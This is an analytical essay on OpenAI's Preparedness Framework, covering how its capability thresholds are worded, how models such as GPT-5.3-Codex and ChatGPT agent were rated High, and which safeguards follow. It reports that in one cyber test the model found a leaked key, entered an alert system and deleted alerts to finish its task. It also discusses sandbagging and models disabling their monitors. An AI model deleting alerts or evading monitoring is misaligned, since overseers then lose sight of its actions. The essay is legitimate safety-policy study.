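# Capability tiers in AI safety frameworks: how a "High" rating triggers safeguards, and the problem of conditions that combine two capabilities

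## What a tiered safety framework is and how its thresholds are worded

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities that future models might have and commits to particular protections once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, under different names. Most frameworks sort models into tiers, with stronger protections for more dangerous models. Developers write the rules in advance because nobody can predict with much confidence what a new model will be able to do, and because a company with a finished model and a launch date is in a poor position to start debating how much danger is acceptable.

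Every such policy follows much the same steps. The developer starts with a harm it fears, such as an attack with a known pathogen by a small group that could not have made the pathogen unaided. It then writes a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm appreciably more likely. Nobody can test for the harm itself, so the developer tests for the capability, usually through something easier to measure. A model that does well enough goes into a tier that requires safeguards.

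OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its biological threshold on the risk of more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups using known agents. A model meets the threshold if it lets novices make such agents. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and check whether the model can work with outside tools, for example to order precursor materials online. A model that meets the threshold is rated High, one of two tiers. OpenAI must then have security controls against theft of the model, and it must have safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to anyone outside the company.

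A tiered framework can fail because its tests measure the wrong skill or its safeguards have gaps. The wording of its thresholds also matters, because the developer's own policy requires a tier's safeguards only if the model meets that tier's written description. A word or two in the description can therefore determine which safeguards are required at a launch a year later, so the wording deserves a closer reading than policy documents usually get.

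### From four levels to two

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with a ladder of "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, divided risk into four categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy), each with four levels from Low to Critical. OpenAI gave a short rationale for every level and acknowledged that its thresholds from Medium upwards were "speculative". It scored each model with and without protections. It could deploy a model only if the score with protections was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower.

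A rise in severity in any one category was enough to trigger these rules. OpenAI explained that capabilities in different domains improve at different rates, so acting when one rises, without waiting for the others, errs on the side of safety. It added that the categories were likely to interact, but did not say how a rule should treat those interactions. That omission matters for every part of the later framework that combines cyber skill with autonomy.

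Governments had taken up the idea by May 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what it would do if a model reached them.

OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and kept only the top two levels, High and Critical. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes High as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as capability that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in how the work was done. It also removed persuasion from the framework entirely and split up the old autonomy category, keeping thresholds for AI self-improvement but dropping them for the ability to act alone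 over long periods or to replicate.

The rule for release also changed. Under the beta, a company official could in principle look up a score. Under version 2, a High model may be released if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this a rather large retreat on commitments, but granted that little had changed in practice, since both versions respond to High risk by adding safeguards until the risk is gone. That seems right. The beta's scores did, however, offer a public scale. With four levels, an outsider could at least argue that a model was just under High and ask what would push it over. Thezvi regretted losing the two lower levels for this reason, while conceding that every decent model would have reached Medium by then anyway.

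OpenAI has used version 2 since then. In May 2026, it published a separate document to meet new legal requirements, in which it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed thresholds that developers across the industry would share. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as one common yardstick, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A perplexity threshold would be a different kind of threshold from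 those in version 2, since perplexity tracks general ability rather than any named danger.

### What earns a capability a threshold

Version 2 covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high on purpose and leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. Even a historic wave of ransomware would fall below the threshold if it cost twenty billion dollars and killed nobody.

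A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI drew in part from a similar list by Meta:

- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in harm on the scale just defined.
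- Net new: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, the harm is immediate, or else nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

A risk has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI excluded persuasion, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed a society-wide response. Thezvi could find only one technical basis for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and thought it was misapplied. He accepted that a harm people can repair once they notice it may well belong outside a framework for catastrophes, but argued that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of repairing any harm.

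His wider objection is to the word "plausible". A list of traceable pathways protects only against dangers that someone at the company has described, and version 2 lacks the beta's provision for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI can add a category when it learns of a new danger, but this works only if the danger becomes apparent before it causes harm. Still, a framework that ties safeguards to thresholds needs some list, because a company cannot write a test for a danger it has not identified. The criticism is a stronger argument against relying on the framework alone than against the criteria themselves.

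Capabilities that fail one of the criteria but still worry OpenAI go into a Research Category. The five are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Some are there because nobody yet knows how to measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the protections that the Tracked Categories depend on. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for all five and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, but it sets no High or Critical level for any of them.

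A capability that is hard to measure gets no threshold, and without a threshold no launch has to be delayed to measure it. This creates an awkward incentive to leave it unmeasured. OpenAI's promise to fund the research partly addresses this. Thezvi proposed a simpler solution, which is to write the High and Critical descriptions anyway, judge them qualitatively for now, and treat a suspected High as High. This is consistent with the framework's logic, since OpenAI already uses judgment in its decisions on the categories it can measure.

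### The six thresholds

The table closely paraphrases the High and Critical descriptions in version 2, keeping OpenAI's capitalised OR because the meaning depends heavily on it. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened target is a system that its owner has configured and defended to resist attack. o1 and o3 are two successive OpenAI models.

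| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control; OR, when connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human intervention |
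| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations, from start to finish, against "reasonably hardened" targets OR by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | With tools attached, finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human intervention; OR devises and carries out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from a broad goal alone |
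| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers in 2024 | Can fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent OR by a generational gain (such as o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

Four of the six descriptions contain an OR, three use a year or a year's progress as the baseline, and none specifies a success rate. In the cyber row, the column on associated harms also mentions what such a model could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

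### Who must be helped to make a weapon

The biological High threshold concerns models that help novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. This excludes complete laymen. The beta set nearly the same minimum, giving an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example, and rated a model Critical if it could help anyone at all make a known weapon. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the beta, questioned whether the two groups were far apart, arguing that a few billion people could get through the course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook. Version 2 has no separate tier for helping laymen. A model that could help them would presumably help novices too, and so count as High.

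In version 2, the High tier covers novices making "known" threats, which is a bigger change than OpenAI advertised. Under the beta, a model also reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat of any strength. OpenAI's reason was that even a weak novel agent is an early sign that catastrophic ones may follow, and that defences such as vaccines are weaker or do not exist. Version 2 covers experts and novel agents only in the Critical tier, and the agents must be "highly dangerous". Thezvi welcomed the new biological definitions as stronger and clearer. They are clearer on the whole, but a model that helps a trained virologist create a new, moderately dangerous agent would have reached High under the beta and now meets neither tier's definition.

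The baseline is the best-drafted part. "Counterfactual" assistance means help beyond what the same person could have managed without the model, so the baseline has to specify which other tools that person has. OpenAI sets it as unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. The fixed date matters because if the baseline were today's tools, including last year's models, each release could add a little to the one before it and none would ever add enough to cross the threshold.

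The date in the self-improvement row is harder to justify, because the comparison is with OpenAI's researchers in 2024, who already had AI assistance. In April 2025, Thezvi asked why the baseline was so late and guessed that, against a 2021 baseline, OpenAI would already have been very close to the High threshold. OpenAI does not explain why it chose 2024. One possible defense is that the company knew how fast its research had gone that year and had found the pace manageable, though this amounts to defining danger as acceleration beyond the company's existing pace.

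The word "enables" also leaves open how many novices must succeed. Suppose that a hundred novices try to produce a known agent with the tools of 2021 and one succeeds, and that another hundred try with the new model and four succeed. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but ninety-six in a hundred still fail. A company could in good faith read "enables" as requiring success by only one novice in ten thousand, or by most of them. The harm that OpenAI sets beside the threshold is some guide. It is a significant rise in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors, and frequency depends on how many people try as well as on how many of them succeed. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, this suggests the stricter reading, in which quite a small share is enough, though the threshold itself doesn't say so.

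The category's title covers both biology and chemistry, and its High threshold refers to biological "or" chemical threats. According to a footnote, however, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially worse, and it uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. A model that is unusually strong in chemistry but weak in biology could therefore meet the threshold as worded without those tests showing it.

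### What must be automated, and against whom

The cyber High threshold describes a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, without specifying whether the operator is a teenager or an intelligence service. It also gives no date, so "existing" could mean the bottlenecks of April 2025, when OpenAI published the text, or those on the day of the assessment, and the difference grows with time. Once criminals can get cheap automated tools elsewhere, a new model has fewer bottlenecks left to remove. The biological threshold has a fixed baseline to prevent this drift, and OpenAI could have included one here.

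Without its adjectives, the threshold rates a model High if it automates complete operations OR if it automates both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. A model that finds serious flaws in common software and writes working attacks on them, but fails halfway through a long intrusion, is High under the second condition. A model that runs known attacks from start to finish against a patched company network, but never finds a new flaw, is High under the first. If the OR were an AND, neither model would be High. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* similarly observed that changing the OR to an AND in the beta's cyber row would have raised the High threshold nearly to Critical. The second condition itself requires both discovery and exploitation, so a model that only finds flaws, however many, does not meet it.

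The complete operations must be against "reasonably hardened" targets, a phrase OpenAI's table does not define. A model might reliably take over unmonitored networks with out-of-date software but reliably fail where defenders run modern detection tools. Many hospitals and town councils have networks more like the first kind. Two evaluators could both follow the text and still disagree about this model's rating. One who takes "reasonably hardened" to mean ordinary commercial practice might well place it in High, while one who has in mind a competent corporate security team would not. The vulnerability route has no hardening condition. It requires instead that the flaws be "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful in a real attack and seems a lower bar.

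Version 2's High threshold for cyber capability is lower than the beta's. In 2023, a High model had to develop "high-value exploits" against hardened targets without human intervention, or carry out operations of that standard from a detailed strategy supplied by a human. OpenAI's example of such an exploit was an attack that takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything. Thezvi judged version 2's cyber thresholds to be "reworded but essentially unchanged". That is fair for the general shape of the tiers, but the new High tier has a lower bar for targets and exploit quality, so a developer that wanted to classify a model cautiously could do so more easily under version 2.

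The Critical threshold changed in the same direction. The beta required zero-day exploits across "all software projects", and *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* recommended "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" instead. Version 2 requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", though the accompanying description of the harm still refers to exploits for all software, a leftover from 2023. The tiers now differ partly in scale, partly in novelty, and partly in whether targets are "reasonably hardened" or "hardened".

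In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model that the company had rated Critical. It explained the threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This wording is plainer than the original, but its meaning is slightly different. It leaves out "of all severity levels" and "critical", and a model that needs no guidance at each step may still get some human help, which the original phrase "without human intervention" would seem to rule out. A summary for general readers does not amend the policy, but it suggests that OpenAI reads the threshold in the more cautious way.

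### Boosting attackers without replacing them

The most serious complaint about the cyber High threshold concerns the word "automating". A model could make a skilled attacker ten times as productive but still need that attacker at every stage. It would not have automated any complete operation, yet defenders would face close to ten times as many attacks. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* raised a version of this objection to the framework's beta version, using a thought experiment about a future model. Large numbers of moderately skilled people could use the model to carry out high-value exploits that had been beyond them, but they would have to intervene repeatedly. The model would have stayed below High because the beta's High threshold required a model to work without human intervention. The essay argued only that it was far from obvious whether releasing such a model would be wrong,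 and that the decision called for caution.

The beta's Medium cyber level covered models of this kind. A model reached that level if it raised an operator's productivity past a set point, for example by saving more than half the time on key tasks. Medium triggered no restrictions, so version 2 removed no protection by dropping it. But it was the only cyber level based on how much a model helps people, and the only one that included a figure, and version 2 has no replacement for it.

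Version 2 can be read in a way that answers the complaint. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling operations, "including by" the two kinds of automation. "Including" normally introduces examples, so a model that removed the bottlenecks another way, such as by making each human attacker vastly more productive, would also be High. But the harm OpenAI describes in the same row again involves automating and scaling existing attacks, which favours the narrower reading, that only the two kinds of automation count. If OpenAI intends the wider reading, it could add a few words to say so.

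A second criticism, made in both the critique of the beta and thezvi's critique of version 2, is that High may be set too high and that a model might pass quickly from High to Critical. Events have given this some support. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later it declared a model Critical in cybersecurity. If the tiers are that close together, a High rating leaves little time to prepare for Critical.

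The self-improvement row has the same problem, but more severely. One of its two indicators of Critical capability is a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time, about four weeks by OpenAI's figures, sustained for several months. Three months at that pace would produce three generations, so, as thezvi pointed out, the model that triggered the indicator would be several generations out of date by the time OpenAI could confirm it. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, so the framework does not rely on it alone. But the leading indicator also sets a very high threshold.

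### Room for judgment

Some of this looseness is deliberate. OpenAI treats test results as indications and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews that evidence. There are decent reasons to work this way. The science of measuring dangerous capabilities is young, and an exact figure set in 2023 would now refer to tests that every current model passes. Even thezvi, who wanted far more detail about the tests, accepted that a company would not want to commit to a fixed set. Exact figures also invite gaming. If High meant a score of 60% on a named test, a developer under pressure would have an incentive to release a model that scored 59%. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* warned that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily meet them without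 making its models safe. A vaguer description also gives an honest evaluator grounds to act on a worrying result that no test was designed to catch.

An evaluator who would prefer not to act can use the same latitude. Outsiders who disagree with the result have little basis for challenging it, since "reasonably hardened" and "meaningful" can be interpreted in most of the ways a company might need. Thezvi argued that the whole document depends on trust, because the leadership makes the final decisions and can revise the text when it likes. That slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, and outsiders can check that reasoning against the published thresholds if those are definite enough.

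The argument for flexibility is mostly about tests, but much of what is unclear in version 2 has nothing to do with them. OpenAI could specify a year for the cyber baseline, as it did for biology, and state roughly what share of novices must succeed before a model has "enabled" them. It could again include the expert who makes a moderately dangerous new agent in one of the two tiers. Each change would leave less room for honest disagreement about a given model, and OpenAI could make all of them while replacing its entire suite of evaluations every six months.

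## How a model is judged to have reached a tier

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a set procedure that ends with the "holistic judgment." The procedure covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agent that only employees will use if it is a large step up in capability. It also covers an existing model when OpenAI changes how people can use it, for instance by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

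### From test scores to a decision

Each covered model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. These are proxy evaluations, which measure something easier to test than the capability threshold itself. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test beforehand, a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. Fixing this score in advance makes a result harder to dismiss when a launch is near. The tests also require few enough resources to repeat for every release.

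Slower studies, called Deep Dives, check whether the automated results are right. OpenAI may ask specialists to try to get dangerous help out of the model, commission laboratory studies, or bring in outside evaluators. It doesn't do this for every model.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not crossed if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, or ask for a Deep Dive. OpenAI presents these as examples, but none of them is a finding of "not High" despite high scores. A group that distrusted high scores would presumably have to gather more evidence before making that finding.

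The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. He can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, which gives them some chance to object.

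More recent accounts leave some doubt about how closely OpenAI follows this process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 has the group review every covered deployment. The difference may just be loose wording in a blog post. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Neither account changes the formal roles, but the quality of a Capabilities Report depends on the people who design and run the tests.

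### Why a test score is a lower bound

OpenAI aims to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model, which may be far more than an ordinary user sees. Its testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try training the model further. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

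A test can miss a large improvement in a model if the testers don't make full use of the model's features. In November 2025, OpenAI released a coding model that could use "compaction", a technique that lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), compaction was a main reason the model did much better on long cyber tasks. But Irregular, an outside security lab, did not have time to make full use of compaction, and in its tests the model did no better than the older GPT-5.

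Refusals can also hide capability, so OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, for example, OpenAI reported 77% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, just under the expert baseline of 80%, but the model passed the baseline once refusals counted as correct.

Other errors push scores up. A model with web access may look up an answer, in which case the test no longer measures reasoning. Proxy tasks also tend to be easier than the real tasks they stand in for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, told OpenAI that benchmarks like its own usually overestimate real-world capabilities in the areas it studies, and that it had never seen them significantly underestimate those capabilities.

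OpenAI and METR are both right, but about different things. A model that breaks into a simulated network might break into harder ones with better tools, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do in tests of that kind. The score is not a lower bound on the damage the model could do to a real bank, which has staff watching for intruders.

### Three skills and three tests

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI looked at past incidents in which attackers had done severe harm by either of the High threshold's two routes (running whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws). It found that every incident had required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced exploits that worked in practice, carry an attack through from goal to result, and do so consistently enough to scale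 up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI uses one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.3-Codex | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag tasks | At least one success in 12 attempts | No material change | GPT-5.2-Codex: about the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, 34 tasks | Success on a single attempt, measured over 3 runs | 90% | GPT-5.2-Codex: 87% |
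| Whole operations | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios | At least one success in 16 attempts | 80% | GPT-5.2-Codex: 53%; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 60% |

A capture-the-flag task hides a piece of text behind a security flaw, and the solver has to exploit the flaw to read it. OpenAI uses publicly available tasks that require professional-level skill and at least two linked steps. But each task has a predetermined solution path and tests technical skills in isolation, so a model can do very well without being able to plan a campaign, impersonate an employee or react to a defender.

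CVE-Bench is a public benchmark built from real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content-management systems. The model gets a general description of its task but no source code or description of the flaw. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws fairly straightforward, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the model finds them every time. Flaws in web applications are less useful for major operations than flaws in operating systems, and OpenAI accepts that the benchmark is a limited measure of overall cyber risk.

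Cyber Range is the most realistic of the tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on it, from eight scenarios to twelve. The model receives an abstract goal inside an emulated network and has to plan an attack and exploit several weaknesses in combination. In one new scenario, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it worked and take over the server. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help. In another scenario, it kept control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which OpenAI had not seen any earlier model do consistently.

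The model failed three scenarios in the table, but one of those failures is debatable. The model had to get past software that watches for intruders, and at first it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it. It then found a key in a log that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used the key to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed the scenario from then on. Recording a fail was reasonable because the scenario was supposed to test something else, but real intruders also look for keys in logs, and OpenAI described the method as realistic.

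Cyber Range has more serious limits in the other direction. Its networks contain less clutter than real ones, which makes the right path easier to find, and they lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. The threshold requires "reasonably hardened" targets, so even a perfect score would leave that part untested. The scoring is also generous because it counts a success after fifteen failures, and an intruder who failed that often would probably have alerted a competent security team long before the sixteenth attempt.

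### How close the call was

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three tests, but its written account gives no figures for those thresholds. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, which is what CVE-Bench tests. If that score decided the matter, the CVE-Bench threshold is above 87% and no higher than 90%. Each model made 102 attempts (three runs of 34 tasks), so the two were only about three successes apart and could easily swap places if OpenAI ran the test again. GPT-5.3-Codex also passed four more Cyber Range scenarios, which is better evidence of a real difference between the models.

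Outside testing by Irregular gave mixed results. On Irregular's own challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% at evading defences. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not rated High in cyber, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different scaffolding, but it gives little evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached a new level of capability. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage operations under realistic constraints, and it solved none of them.

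Experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed source software, and saw it still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. These results are closer to the threshold's wording about discovering flaws than any capture-the-flag score, though a bug still has to be turned into a working attack.

### How an OR became an AND

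Under OpenAI's framework, either of two kinds of automation is enough for a High rating. In its three-skill analysis, however, OpenAI treats excelling on all three tests as necessary for High. A model could therefore find and exploit one flaw after another but stay below High because it failed on Cyber Range, a consequence that OpenAI does not discuss.

OpenAI argues for requiring all three skills because every incident it studied had required them. But that total includes the skills the attackers already had. A criminal group that runs disciplined operations but lacks new exploits would need only the exploits from a model. A model that supplied them would remove the group's bottleneck, which is what the High threshold is about. The three-skill test makes good sense for a model acting alone, but less for one working with capable people.

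The Safety Advisory Group may have had a related worry. OpenAI reported that when the group reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it recommended exploring whether to consider routes to cyber harm beyond the two in the framework. The group also asked for harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

### What "cannot rule out" means

In that November review, the group recommended against a High rating. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had fallen short on both the capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, and OpenAI reasoned that even occasional mistakes would rule out attacks at scale if they kept recurring. Irregular had similarly judged that the model could give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

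The reasoning works because OpenAI treats success on all three tests as necessary for High. A model that fails any of them is therefore not High. But passing all three does not establish that a model is High, because the tests leave out so much of what a real operation involves.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule this out. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not include precautionary classification among the three decisions it lists for the Safety Advisory Group, although the list is open-ended and the practice fits its purpose.

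A "not High" rating is also uncertain. If a score is only a lower bound, a model that fails a test may still have the skill, because it might have passed with better scaffolding. OpenAI can allow for this by setting the indicative thresholds well below the level that would worry it. It calls them "canary" thresholds in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which suggests that it means them as early warnings, though outsiders can't tell how early without the figures.

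### The biology precedent

OpenAI made its first precautionary rating in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the agent as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explained in the agent's system card that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that the improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together carry a model over the threshold.

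This argument differs from the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had passed every indicative threshold that OpenAI had set. The agent's results did not look like a breakthrough. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%, and on a virology test it did no better than its predecessors. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis, likewise found the agent's results similar to those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The argument from small steps suits biology because the threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline. Small gains therefore add up, and a slight gain over o3 can be enough to reach the threshold if o3 was already close.

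The deeper studies found more than the automated tests did. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found that the agent combined background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in a single exchange better than earlier models did.

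OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts use the agent for three to five hours each. They thought it could save trained people a great deal of time, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience. They were less worried about inexperienced users, who would still need practical skills and judgment, and they noted that the agent's errors could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's time. The High threshold is about novices, and the most direct evidence was weakest for them. The experts' findings did not support a confident conclusion either way about whether the agent had reached the threshold.

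### What precaution gains and what it costs

The main advantage of not waiting for proof is time. A laboratory study of whether novices can follow a model's advice may take months, and only eleven weeks separated the releases of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that waited for proof might run the model without safeguards and get its answer only after the model had been replaced. Leaving safeguards off a model that needs them is also a much worse mistake than adding them unnecessarily, because it could contribute to a catastrophe rather than inconvenience some legitimate users. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) praised the ChatGPT agent rating for this reason and recommended the approach to other developers.

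Precaution also shifts the burden of proof. OpenAI applies safeguards if it cannot rule out High, so staff who want to launch without them have to produce evidence that the model is below that tier. If the rule instead required proof that the model had reached High, inconclusive evidence would favour an unrestricted launch.

The drawback is that the rating no longer shows what the model can do. "High" may mean that OpenAI has shown a model to be dangerous, or that its tests have become too easy to show that the model is safe. Readers rarely distinguish between the two. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT agent's rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Altman himself called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding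 capabilities*, quoted OpenAI's caveat about definitive evidence, but still said his remark meant that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully enable real-world cyber harm.

This matters because precautionary ratings can last, as they have in biology. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025, and in February 2026 it was still "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, as it had the rest of the GPT-5 series. With the safeguards already in place, OpenAI has less reason to pay for the studies that would settle the question. But it still needs to know where a model stands within the High tier to notice when one is approaching Critical. An uncertain assessment can lead to a firmer one. OpenAI first warned that its later model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, then announced a positive finding after further tests.

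OpenAI could keep the benefits and avoid much of the confusion by publishing with each rating which tier's safeguards it is applying and whether it has found that the model meets the threshold or has only been unable to rule that out. Its system cards already contain both facts, but the headline rating combines them in one word. The same safeguards can apply in either case. For both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI stated that treating the model as High activated the safeguards for that tier.

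## What safeguards the High tier requires

The safeguards a High rating triggers depend on the Tracked Category. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three kinds: security controls against model theft and tampering, misuse safeguards against people who would use a model to cause severe harm, and misalignment safeguards against a model that causes such harm itself.

| Tracked Category | Security controls | Misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards |
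|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None | None |

Every row requires security controls. The other safeguards depend on them, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without OpenAI's monitors and train away its refusals. OpenAI therefore promises to have security controls in place while a High model is in development, whereas misuse safeguards only have to be ready by release.

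The self-improvement row has no misuse safeguards, which makes sense because the danger there doesn't come from customers. OpenAI treats a High rating in this category mainly as a warning to complete its safety and security investments before a model reaches Critical. It is harder to understand why the row also has no misalignment safeguards. A model that gave every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a mid-career engineer would be working throughout the company's code, and OpenAI lists loss of human control among the risks of the Critical tier.

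Only the cyber row requires misalignment safeguards. A model that is good at breaking into computers might also be able to break out of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI does not define "large-scale", and people later disputed whether the requirement also depends on a model's autonomy.

### From a rating to a Safeguards Report

OpenAI chooses safeguards separately for each deployment. It lists the plausible ways the deployment could lead to severe harm and picks safeguards against each. It then decides how to measure whether each safeguard works and sets an "efficacy threshold". For example, if the danger is that a criminal group will use the model to write exploits, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, decide how much effort it should take to get past the refusals, and then pay experts to try.

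A Safeguards Report collects the results, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one launch to the next, so a new High model may need little new testing. It also promises to start work early if a model looks likely to reach a threshold. It did so in biology, outlining its preparations in June 2025, a month before it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

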